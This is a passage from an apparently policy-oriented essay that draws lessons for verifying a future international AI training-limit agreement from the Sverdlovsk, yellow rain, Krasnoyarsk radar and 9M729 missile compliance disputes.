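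Five of the patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes near Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the men went home each evening, so they had probably caught the disease during the daytime that week. The researchers mapped where 66 patients, living and dead, had probably been during those days. Sixty were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.

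Airport weather records showed the wind blowing along this strip for most of 2 April, but in fewer than 2 per cent of reports for the rest of the month. The first people fell ill on 4 April. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

The cloud of spores widened as it thinned, which helps answer the objection that a leak should have caused far more cases close to the compound. The researchers calculated that the dose at the centre of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 kilometres, while the total dose across its width fell only by a factor of 4. Some victims fell ill about six weeks after the release, which seemed late, but experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks. The researchers could not explain why no victim was younger than 24.

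The map showed where and when the spores were released, but not what the laboratory was doing with them. Laboratory officials said they had been working on a vaccine, which the convention allows. The estimated release was between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, too little to indicate a weapons stockpile. Proof of a breach came from defectors, who described a large weapons programme, and from Yeltsin, who admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the convention. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who inspected Soviet laboratories, recounts both in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002).

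### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. He accused the Soviet Union of supplying mycotoxins, poisons made by moulds, to communist forces in Laos and Cambodia. Many of the reported victims were Hmong, an ethnic minority the CIA had recruited to fight the communists in Laos. Refugees described aircraft releasing a yellow liquid that fell like rain, and said that vomiting, blisters and bleeding followed. Two American reports in 1982 listed about 400 alleged attacks.

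Besides the interviews, the United States had leaves and twigs with yellow spots, and laboratory results showing toxins called trichothecenes. In January 1982 a British government scientist examined one of the samples under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the attackers had added the pollen to carry the toxin into victims' lungs.

*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) sets out a simpler explanation, that the yellow spots were honeybee faeces. Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen in the spots came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and that no two spots had the same mixture, even on one leaf. A weapon made in a Soviet factory should have been more uniform. Thomas Seeley, who studied bees, recognised the spots as honeybee faeces. In March 1984, in Thailand, Seeley, Meselson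 and a Thai bee expert observed a shower of faeces that covered an acre, produced by wild bees flying too high to be easily seen.

This explained the spots but not the toxins. Nearly all the positive results came from one laboratory at the University of Minnesota. It had previously worked with larger amounts of the same toxins, which might have contaminated its samples. The highest level it reported was 143 parts per million, in a sample from Laos. American and British government laboratories tested portions of that sample and could not confirm the result. The American laboratory found no trichothecenes in any of the 251 environmental samples it tested.

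Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had broken down in storage. *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker 2001) reports a result that supports this reply, from a US Navy scientist who found that trichothecenes vanished from leaves in less than a week. But the Navy result also weakens the original finding, because the Minnesota laboratory received its strongest sample seven months after the alleged attack.

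The interviews also had problems. In 1979 an army team's interpreters selected only refugees who said they had witnessed attacks. From 1983 to 1986 a joint team from the State and Defense Departments checked earlier testimony in Thailand. One man who had claimed to see attacks "with his own eyes" told the team that he had heard about them from others. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos supposedly took place denied ever experiencing one. In 1985 the team reported that the information was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions, a finding the US government never publicly acknowledged.

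The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, had voted in December 1980 for an inquiry. Laos and Vietnam refused to admit the investigators, who had to rely on interviews with refugees. Two years later they reported that they could not say the allegations had been proved, but also could not disregard circumstantial evidence of "some sort of toxic chemical substance".

The United States has never withdrawn the charge, though Robert Gates admitted at his 1991 confirmation hearings for CIA director that the agency's similar allegation about Afghanistan had been false. Tucker found that three of the original intelligence analysts still stood by their conclusions on Laos and Cambodia two decades later. He considers the matter unresolved and suggests that the attackers may have used an unknown chemical rather than a toxin. Meselson and Robinson conclude that nobody used chemical or biological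 weapons there, apart from riot-control agents such as tear gas. They note that nobody recovered a chemical munition, and that disease, smoke and blast injuries could account for the symptoms.

*Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, by Katz and Singer, makes the most detailed case for attacks. In 2007 they reviewed 8,529 pages of declassified documents, divided the evidence into 12 blocks, and scored each block for reliability and for how well it supported three explanations. Deliberate attacks averaged 7.6 out of 10, natural causes 5.4 and fabrication 3. They concluded that attacks had taken place but could not identify the agent. They also found that refugees' reports from 1979 to 1982 matched other intelligence, such as known battles and flight paths, more than 60 per cent of the time.

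The scores are less precise than they look because they depend on the researchers' own rankings, as Katz and Singer acknowledge. The match with battles is also weak evidence of poison, since refugees who had fled bombing might well blame a yellow shower for their injuries. Neither side is quite disinterested, as Katz was a State Department consultant and Meselson had been the charge's leading critic. On balance, physical evidence no longer supports the toxin charge, and the use of some other chemical remains possible but poorly supported.

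### What early evidence could have settled

Meselson was sceptical of both accusations in the 1980s and proved much too generous to the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk. The American government was right about Sverdlovsk and probably wrong about the toxins. The reputation of an accuser or a critic was therefore a poor guide to either case. Better evidence was within reach:

| | Sverdlovsk | Yellow rain |
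|---|---|---|
| Early access | Investigators could have mapped the victims within weeks, using hospital records | Investigators could have examined victims, collected fresh samples and looked for munitions |
| Preserved samples | Tissue from autopsies could show whether victims had inhaled spores or eaten them | Later laboratories could have retested the disputed toxin samples |
| Independent laboratories | Foreign pathologists could have checked the Soviet diagnosis | Blind tests of divided samples could have exposed false positives before Haig spoke |

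Some autopsy tissue from Sverdlovsk survived. Russian pathologists who had performed the autopsies published evidence in 1993 that the victims had inhaled anthrax spores, and Medical Xpress (2016) reported that scientists had since recovered the strain's genome from the specimens.

The yellow rain samples no longer exist, according to Katz and Singer, so nobody can repeat the tests to resolve the two sides' disagreements. They disagree even about the controls, the samples from people who nobody claimed had been attacked. Katz and Singer state that every control was negative, but Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 report by an army intelligence analyst that lists 24 positives among 146 controls. If that report is right, finding the toxins in a refugee's blood did not show that the refugee had been attacked.

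### Access without agreed rules

American and British teams did eventually get into Soviet laboratories. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed research at one of them, defected to Britain in 1989, and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed under pressure to allow visits. In January 1991 the teams went to four institutes of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that carried out weapons research. At Obolensk their hosts cited quarantine rules to keep them out of aerosol test chambers. At Koltsovo officials contradicted technicians who had admitted working on smallpox.

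Soviet inspectors then visited four American sites. They saw the decaying remains of a weapons programme that the United States had ended in 1969, but claimed that the programme had only been mothballed.

In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on further visits to non-military sites, but not on what counted as one site. Where a suspected plant shared its grounds with another organisation, Russia insisted that the site ended at the legal boundary between them. The visitors could see the neighbouring premises only if they gave up a visit elsewhere. They found signs of illicit work since 1975, including large production lines in hardened buildings, but never gained access to the military laboratories. The talks lapsed in 1996.

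For the return visits, Russia chose two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its trade secrets that it opened them only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly believes that the industry's anger over the visits contributed to the American rejection in 2001 of a protocol that would have set up inspections for every party.

### Preserving evidence from the first query

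Access rules for AI sites may take years to negotiate, and a government may still refuse a challenge inspection. A duty to preserve evidence is easier to accept because it does not require letting inspectors in. It also keeps a late investigation worthwhile. Meselson and colleagues reached Sverdlovsk 13 years after the outbreak and still found victims' graves, relatives and autopsy notes. A forbidden training run might leave much less evidence, since operators routinely overwrite logs and delete old copies of models to save space.

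The duty to preserve records should therefore begin with the first query, before anyone alleges a breach. The operator would stop deleting logs, saved model copies, code, training data, and power and network records for the period in question. The seals and digital fingerprints suggested earlier for tested models could protect these records too. Preserving the records would not count as an admission of wrongdoing, but deleting them after the query would be a breach, whatever they contained.

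The storage required should be manageable. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, so 100 copies need 20 terabytes. Repeating part of the run would require saving more data with each copy, perhaps several times as much, but a large data centre could still store it easily. To stop a rival from burdening developers with endless queries, the duty could lapse after 90 days unless the question remained open. The parties would also need a minimum retention period for all large runs, because a query cannot recover files that the operator has already deleted.

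The accuser should also have a duty to keep its original sensor readings, images and calculations, and to record who has handled them. If it later relies on this evidence, a second laboratory should be able to examine a copy.

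## Why the Krasnoyarsk dispute was settled and the 9M729 dispute ended the INF Treaty

Strong evidence does not settle a dispute if the accused government has reasons to keep denying the breach. In 1983 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the breach for six years, then admitted it and agreed to demolish the radar. In 2013 the United States accused Russia of developing a cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729, that the INF Treaty prohibited. That dispute also lasted six years, but ended with the United States leaving the treaty and Russia keeping the missile.

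### A radar in the wrong place

The ABM Treaty restricted large radars because they take longer to build than the rest of a missile defence. A country that already had suitable radars in its interior could add interceptors fairly quickly and defend its whole territory. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a 1988 memorandum to the US secretary of state, Nitze and Timbie recalled that both sides had recognised this in 1972. Article VI(b) therefore allowed new early-warning radars, which detect approaching missiles, only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar placed this way could give warning but could not track warheads over the country and guide interceptors towards them.

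The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 450 miles (about 720 kilometres) from the nearest Soviet border, the one with Mongolia, according to a press article of the time, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. It faced northeast, across a vast stretch of Soviet territory.

Soviet planners wanted the radar to cover the country's northeastern approaches. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), which draws on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, explains why the site was chosen. Building at a lawful site near Norilsk would have meant brutal Arctic weather and no nearby infrastructure. After much internal debate, the defence minister and the General Staff chose the inland site, mainly because it was cheaper. They also had a public explanation that was not entirely false. The treaty allowed space-tracking radars anywhere, so Soviet officials would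 say this was one of them.

The United States raised the issue of the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission in 1983, and in January 1984 it told Congress that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation. Soviet officials said the radar was for space tracking. Podvig and Woolf report that they also suggested a definition of "periphery" that would have made the site lawful.

In March 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to defend American territory against missiles. The plan was incompatible with the ABM Treaty. The accusation of Soviet cheating helped his administration answer SDI's critics, but it was sound. Satellites could show where the radar stood and which way it faced, so the main factual question was its purpose. Prominent American supporters of arms control, including Gerard Smith, the treaty's chief American negotiator, also rejected the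 Soviet explanation.

The claim that the radar was dangerous was much weaker. Some experts thought it could direct interceptors protecting Soviet missile fields, but Podvig and Woolf conclude that it was clearly an early-warning radar, unsuited to guiding interceptors, and that the United States did not need to offset it militarily. The breach still mattered, because a government that ignores one inconvenient rule may ignore others. But since the radar posed little immediate danger, the United States could spend years arguing about it.

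The Soviet Union responded by accusing the United States of violating the treaty with new early-warning radars at Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in England, neither of which is on the edge of American territory. The United States replied that it was modernising radars that predated the treaty, which restricted only future ones. Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit. In October 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop building at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped work on its two radars, but the United States refused.

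### From denial to demolition

In September 1987, Soviet officials let three members of the US Congress visit the unfinished radar at Krasnoyarsk. The ABM Treaty gave nobody the right to inspect it, and foreigners almost never saw secret Soviet military sites. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* suggested that the tour might be a way to acknowledge a mistake without saying anything.

The visitors concluded that the radar's location and direction broke the treaty, but largely agreed that it could not manage a missile defence. They also doubted that it would be much use for tracking objects in space, which undermined the main Soviet argument. Soviet representatives had to concede the point about tracking in the Standing Consultative Commission.

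The two sides also disagreed about the remedy. The Soviet Union suggested freezing construction, converting the radar to another use, or having international staff run it, while the United States insisted on demolition. In July 1988 Viktor Karpov, formerly the deputy Soviet commissioner and by then the Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert, offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The United States did not accept this condition, which would have constrained SDI.

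A review of the ABM Treaty broke up at the end of August without agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the United States called new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" while the radar stood. The United States also warned that it might declare a material breach, a violation serious enough under treaty law to let it suspend or end the treaty.

Within weeks, Secretary of State George Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, were privately discussing how to resolve the dispute. Nitze and Timbie recommended that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar and salvage what it could for other uses, perhaps a space facility. A joint statement would express satisfaction with the ABM Treaty, but the United States would not commit to keeping it. Under the memorandum, the Soviet Union would have to remove the transmitting and receiving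 antennas and the buildings that held them. The power supply and support buildings might stay, provided what remained did not let the Soviet Union build a forbidden radar there any faster than the 1972 negotiators had assumed.

The Soviet government still resisted a confession. It transferred the station to the Academy of Sciences, but this satisfied nobody in Washington. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said the dispute had become a matter of "face". The Soviets were as determined to avoid an admission as the Americans were to extract one.

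In September 1989 Shevardnadze told the secretary of state, James Baker, that Krasnoyarsk was an early-warning radar, built there for convenience and to save money. Mikhail Gorbachev promised in a letter to President George H. W. Bush to take it down without conditions. In October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Dismantling began in May 1990, which The Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) described as an attempt to remove an obstacle to a strategic arms treaty.

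That treaty was START, which Gorbachev wanted badly. American officials had reportedly warned that they would find it difficult to conclude START and get it through the Senate while the radar remained. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* observed at the time that admitting the breach also removed one of the American arguments for SDI. A better chance of getting START and weakening the case for SDI mattered more to the Soviet Union than an unfinished radar of modest value.

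### Two kinds of test

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but not missiles carried by ships or aircraft. A party could test those from land if it used a fixed launcher that served only for testing. In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, alleged that Russia had exploited this exemption.

According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. An observer could take the long flights for lawful tests of a naval missile and the short ones for lawful tests of an army missile. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a prohibited range. They began in the late 2000s, and Russia had completed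 the programme by 2015.

The American case therefore rested on showing that both sets of tests used the same missile. Russia apparently insisted that the missile in the long flights was not the 9M729. Podvig and Woolf judge that by all indications the United States had convincing evidence that it was, but it never released that evidence to Russia or the public. Photographs alone would not have settled the question, because the 9M729 closely resembled other missiles from the same design bureau. Russia also could not clear itself just by pointing to short flights from the mobile launcher, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover before running out of fuel, even if it had never flown that far.

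American intelligence noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008, and the Obama administration began telling members of Congress about it in late 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The administration first raised its concerns with Russia in May 2013 and published its finding in July 2014, without identifying the missile or giving its evidence. President Obama also wrote to Vladimir Putin to propose talks.

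The Special Verification Commission, the treaty's consultative body, had not met since 2003 and did not formally take up the complaint until November 2016. Russia apparently deployed the missile the next month.

A year later Christopher Ford, a US National Security Council official, publicly named the 9M729 in a speech, as CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reported. The commission held one more session, in December 2017. The public did not learn how the alleged violation worked until Coats's statement, more than five years after the first complaint.

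The United States maintained that it had told Russia enough in private. By 2018 it said it had supplied the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and Russia's designation for the launcher's chassis. Podvig and Woolf think Russia could almost certainly identify the missile from what it received. But they argue that the United States made a settlement harder by releasing details piecemeal and waiting so long to involve the commission.

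The United States had reasons to be cautious about publishing its evidence. The Diplomat (2018) suggested that the Obama administration may have published no "smoking gun" partly because the violation was less straightforward than outsiders had assumed. No single launch proved the violation. Coats also said that Russia kept asking for more information to work out how the United States had detected the missile. The Americans had faced the same problem over Soviet telemetry.

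### Denial, display and withdrawal

Until Ford named the missile, Russian officials said they did not know which one the United States meant. They then acknowledged the 9M729 but denied that it could fly a prohibited distance. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said Russia had tested it to its maximum range in September 2017 and it had flown less than 480 kilometres.

Russia also accused the United States of violating the treaty with target missiles, armed drones and the Mk-41 launcher. The launcher charge was the most troublesome. The US Navy fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from Mk-41 launchers on its ships, and the United States had installed the same kind of launcher on land in Romania to fire missile-defence interceptors. Russia argued that the land launchers could also fire Tomahawks. The United States replied that they lacked the equipment to do so.

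The two governments made similar arguments. The Americans said a Russian land-based missile was the same as one tested under the naval exemption, and the Russians said an American land-based launcher was the same as a naval one. But the American evidence was stronger. The Federation of American Scientists' *The INF Treaty Officially Died Today* concluded that Russia was probably violating the treaty and the United States probably was not.

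In October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russia's violation and the missiles of China, which had never joined. Topychkanov and Davis recount in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament* that European allies persuaded him to give Russia a last chance. On 4 December the United States declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to return to compliance.

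At a meeting in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not fly a prohibited distance if the United States demonstrated that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused, arguing that an inspection would not reveal how far the missile could fly, and demanded that Russia destroy the missiles, their launchers and the supporting equipment.

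Russia held its own display eight days later, showing a launcher and a missile canister to foreign military attachés and journalists. It said that the 9M729 was about half a metre longer than the lawful 9M728 because it had a bigger warhead and a different guidance system. It put the new missile's range at 480 kilometres, ten less than the old one's. A Russian general also said that all surface-to-surface missile tests at the site between 2008 and 2014, except those of intercontinental missiles, had stayed below the treaty's limit. He did not make clear whether this included naval missiles fired from land, which was the central question.

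The United States and most of its allies did not attend the exhibition. They were right that a canister proves little about a missile's range, and Topychkanov and Davis note that it is unclear whether this one contained a 9M729. But American experts could have attended and asked about the long flights in front of the press without accepting the Russian account. Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, had proposed such an exhibition a year earlier, when there was more time to follow it up (Pifer (2018), in *Russia Denies it Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It*).

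The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of its own. It fired the missile from a Mk-41 launcher, though the Pentagon said the system differed from the one in Romania.

Better public evidence about the 9M729's range appeared only during the war in Ukraine. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had been firing the missile at Ukraine, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). A military source told Reuters that one of the missiles had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, two and a half times the range Russia had declared. Reuters also reviewed images of fragments marked 9M729 from a village over 600 kilometres from Russian territory. When asked about the report, the Kremlin's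 spokesman referred journalists to the defence ministry, according to Dawn's *Kremlin refers questions to defence ministry on Russian missile strikes on Ukraine* (2025).

The flight distance was reported by a country at war with Russia, and Russian engineers could have modified the missile after 2019. Even so, the reports make Russia's denial much harder to believe.

### Where the disputes differed

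| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|
| Facts both sides accepted | The radar's location and direction | The missile's existence, but only after November 2017; never its range or the link between its tests |
| What satellites could show | A building 30 storeys high, long before it could operate | A missile that looked much like lawful ones |
| Use of the treaty body | In the first year of the dispute | Three and a half years after the first complaint |
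| Inspection rights | None, but the Soviet Union allowed a visit | Expired in 2001; the United States declined to attend the display |
| Cost of returning to compliance | An unfinished radar | Several battalions of deployed missiles, and possibly other launchers |
| Linked negotiation | START | No comparable bargain |
| Interest in keeping the treaty | Strong in Moscow, weaker in Washington | Doubtful in Moscow, and in Washington by late 2018 |

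Inspection rights mattered less than one might expect, since the Krasnoyarsk dispute was settled under the ABM Treaty, which never included any. The congressional visit to the radar was useful because the visitors could judge the disputed facts by looking. For the 9M729, inspectors would have needed to measure fuel tanks and compare the missile with the one used in the long flights. The INF Treaty's inspections were designed for the missiles of the 1980s and did not provide for this even before they expired.

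The Soviet Union could also give up its radar more easily than Russia could give up the 9M729. The Soviet Union had spent a great deal on the radar but was not yet relying on it, while Russia was about to deploy the 9M729 by the time the Special Verification Commission discussed it. Some experts also believed that the missile used the same launcher as Russia's lawful Iskander missiles. If so, Topychkanov and Davis point out, an admission would have required Russia to destroy that launcher along with the banned missile.

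### Explanations for the two outcomes

Podvig and Woolf attribute the outcomes mainly to political commitment, arguing that disputes get settled when both governments see arms control as a way to deal with their security problems. This fits Gorbachev's concession and the case of the RS-24 missile, which both sides chose to accommodate under START. In the INF dispute, the Obama administration wanted to save the treaty, but Russia showed little interest in a settlement, and the Trump administration came to doubt the treaty's value.

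However, commitment cannot simply mean attachment to the treaty in dispute. The Reagan administration wanted SDI, and even its proposed compromise avoided committing to the ABM Treaty. START gave both governments a reason to settle. Commitment also does not explain why Gorbachev, who sought arms control from soon after he took power in 1985, waited until 1989 to settle. By then the Soviet explanation had lost its credibility and the Americans had rejected every lesser remedy.

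The reasoning here could also be circular, since it is easy to decide after a treaty collapses that the parties were never committed to it. For Russia, at least, there is evidence from before the collapse. Russian leaders began suggesting that they might leave the INF Treaty soon after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, according to Russia Matters. American officials say that Russia's defence minister proposed a joint withdrawal in 2007.

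*Five Years without the INF Treaty* (Chekov 2024) lists the Russian grievances. The Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty had also eliminated the Soviet Oka missile, whose declared range was only 400 kilometres, but it did not limit the sea- and air-launched missiles in which the United States was ahead. China, which the treaty did not bind, had built a missile force that relied mainly on ground-launched missiles of the banned ranges.

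A second explanation, American secrecy, is only partial. It accounts for the lack of agreed facts and for the doubts of outsiders, who still cannot check the test evidence from open data, as The Insider's *With neighbors like these* points out. But the Russian government already knew how far its own missile could fly, and Coats said that it refused to answer questions about the long flights even after the United States had given it detailed information about them. In the Krasnoyarsk case, the main evidence was public, and the Soviet Union still denied the breach for six years. American openness would probably have made Russia's denial less convincing abroad, but it might not have ended it.

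Others blamed the collapse on deliberate Russian cheating. Pifer (2019), in *Moscow and Washington Are Heading Down a Very Risky Path*, called the missile the primary cause of the treaty's end. But Pavel Podvig, in The Moscow Times (2017), doubted that the violation was "blatant" and "deliberate". Viktor Mizin, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2018, thought Russia was more likely engaged in brinkmanship, perhaps to soften the American position on missile defence.

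Jeffrey Lewis had already argued in Arms Control Wonk (2015) that this was more than a technicality. The treaty had required the United States to destroy the ground-launched version of its Tomahawk, and Russia now had an army missile from a similar family of naval missiles, with its own launcher. The pattern of tests that Coats described and the later reports from Ukraine favour Lewis's view.

But the Soviet Union had also knowingly put its radar on a forbidden site, so deliberate cheating does not explain why only the Krasnoyarsk dispute was settled. It also does not explain why the United States left the INF Treaty, since it could have stayed in and kept pressing Russia, as it had done with the Soviet Union under the ABM Treaty in the 1980s.

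American interest in missiles to counter China helps explain that choice. Trump cited China when he announced the withdrawal, and leaving the treaty freed the United States to deploy ground-launched missiles in Asia. But this interest doesn't explain the original accusation, which came from an administration that wanted to preserve the treaty. NATO allies, some of which had seen the evidence, also supported the American finding. In the 1980s, SDI similarly gave the United States a reason to leave the ABM Treaty, yet the Krasnoyarsk dispute was settled.

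The most convincing explanation is that the disputes differed in how committed Moscow was to arms control and how much it had to give up to comply. Gorbachev could trade a radar of limited use for progress on START. By 2017 Russia resented the INF Treaty and had a working missile that it wanted, and the United States was offering little in return for giving the missile up. American secrecy and the late use of the commission probably made matters worse, because they wasted the years before deployment, when Russia would have given up less by cancelling the missile. It is uncertain whether an earlier and more open complaint would have succeeded, since relations were deteriorating quickly by 2014 and the United States was asking Russia to admit a violation before discussing how to correct it.

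### What an AI agreement could settle in advance

The parties could avoid exemptions that depend on what someone intends to do later. The INF Treaty permitted long test flights of missiles destined for ships but not of missiles destined for trucks. An AI agreement might similarly exempt large training runs for weather forecasting. A developer could then train a big model under the exemption and use a second, small run to teach it to write software, and each run would look lawful on its own. To prevent this, the exempt computation could count in full as soon as anyone used the model for another purpose. Developers would declare exempt runs beforehand and deposit a digital fingerprint of the resulting model to help inspectors trace later models back to it.

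In an AI agreement, inspection rights should last as long as the limits do and should cover new kinds of chips and data centres without renegotiation. Anderson and Nelson, in *The INF Treaty*, call that treaty a spectacular success but inflexible and time-bound. Its inspections ended in 2001, several years before Russia began testing the 9M729, the missile that led to the treaty's end.

The agreement could also keep governments from bypassing the consultative body for long. A government that raised an allegation through ordinary diplomatic channels would have to bring it to that body within about a week and name the data centre, the dates, the suspected amount of computation and the rule it believed the other side had broken. It would not have to reveal how it knew. These details could still help a violator guess the source, so a government with a very sensitive source may prefer to begin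 with a general question. But it should not publicly announce a violation while the accused can still plausibly claim not to know which training run is at issue.

The accused party should be able to return to compliance by accepting an agreed remedy while still denying the breach, as governments often did in the Standing Consultative Commission. A good test of the remedy, from Nitze and Timbie, is whether the violator could quickly rebuild what it gave up. Suppose a developer deletes a model trained with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP but keeps a copy saved when training was 90 per cent complete. If the whole run took 35 days on a thousand H100 chips, the same chips could finish it again in three or four days. The remedy would therefore have to cover the saved copies, and perhaps the specially prepared training data.

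Checking that remedy would be harder than it was at Krasnoyarsk. Satellite images could show workers taking down a 30-storey radar, but no inspector can be sure that every copy of a file is gone. The United States could also wait six years for the Soviet concession because the radar was unfinished and not very dangerous, whereas a forbidden model might be in use within weeks.

No clause can make a government keep wanting an agreement, or guarantee that another negotiation as attractive as START will be available when a dispute arises. The parties can make compliance more valuable by tying benefits to it, such as continued access to advanced chips, but this may not deter a state that expects to gain a decisive lead by breaking the limit. They also cannot control countries that stay outside the agreement. A limit between the United States and China would come under strain if developers elsewhere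 began to catch up, much as the INF Treaty did while China built missiles that the United States and Russia were barred from having. The parties could agree to review the limit when an outsider's training runs approach it, which would at least let a dissatisfied government ask for changes before it decided to cheat or leave.

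## Deciding and responding while doubt remains

A government that has asked its questions and seen what it can of a suspected site may still have to decide what to do without being sure whether the other side cheated. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US arms control agency, posed a simpler version of this problem in a *Foreign Affairs* article of January 1961. While governments were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, he asked what would happen after somebody detected one. Iklé (1960) had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh what it gains by cheating.

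*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes the two kinds of military response that Iklé distinguished. Restorative measures return the injured state to the position it would have held without the agreement. They deter poorly, because a violator gains if it escapes notice and is no worse off than before if it is caught. Iklé summed this up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures leave the violator worse off, but the injured state must be ready to spend more on defence and to risk a faster arms race. Iklé did not expect world opinion to substitute for these measures, because the public soon forgets violations.

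Under an AI agreement, the obvious restorative measure would be to let the injured state train a model as large as the forbidden one. That makes sense if the parties mainly fear falling behind each other, but it adds to the danger if they fear that such a model might escape human control. Iklé also assumed that the violation was real. If the violation is uncertain, the injured state has to consider how its response would affect a party that had kept its word.

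### Breaches as problems and as temptations

Chayes and Chayes (1993), two American lawyers who had served in government, argued in *On Compliance* that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They said violations more often result from unclear wording, governments' lack of means to comply, or changes that take longer than the treaty allows. Four years after the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals was signed, for example, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption, as required. Most of the others were developing countries that could not compile the figures without help.

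On this view, an accused state's explanation works like a defence in court, and if the other parties accept it, there was no violation. Chayes and Chayes considered almost all the American charges against the Soviet Union open to honest dispute, except the one about the Krasnoyarsk radar. When guilt is uncertain, they would ask questions, clarify the rule, offer help where needed and tolerate small departures as long as the parties keep to the basic bargain.

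Their own article describes a case in which tolerance may have backfired. Before it built the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Soviet Union put radars of another type up to 400 kilometres from its borders, arguably outside the "periphery" where the ABM Treaty allowed them. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged Soviet planners to put the next radar even farther inland.

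*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) objected that good compliance figures prove little, because states choose which treaties to sign. It compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces. Most treaties, it argued, ask states to do little that they would not have done anyway. The paper called a treaty "deep" if it requires states to depart greatly from what they would have done without it, and argued that deep treaties need enforcement.

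They illustrated this with two states that each start with a tariff of 100 per cent and promise to cut it. Each gains from the other's cut but gains more by cheating, and as the promised cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their example, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. A penalty works if the cheating state loses at least as much from it as it gained by cheating, whether or not the penalty seems fair.

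The example takes for granted that each state can see whether the other cheated. Suppose instead that a state conducts 20 lawful training runs a year and that each has a 5 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in the year is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

If the other side answered any alarm with permanent retaliation, the agreement would probably not survive its first year, even though nobody had cheated.

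Both camps cite the rules on oil discharges from tankers as support for their view. From 1954 an international maritime body limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but captains widely ignored the limits because no one could measure their discharges. In 1978 the regulators required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which kept oil out of the discharged water, and nearly all shipowners complied. Chayes and Chayes stress that port officials could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues reply that officials could also detain a ship without them, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Both explanations are probably right, since detention would have been hard to justify if officials could not be sure that a ship had broken the rule.

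A strict training limit would be deep in this sense, because it would ask states to give up a technology they expect to bring wealth and military power. The warning about enforcement therefore applies with some force. But the parties could attach the firmest penalties to conduct that is easy to establish, such as missing a deadline, deleting logs after a query or refusing entry to inspectors. A state that answered promptly would face only questions and temporary measures while the facts remained unclear. States would also gain much less from keeping the facts unclear.

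### Who decides

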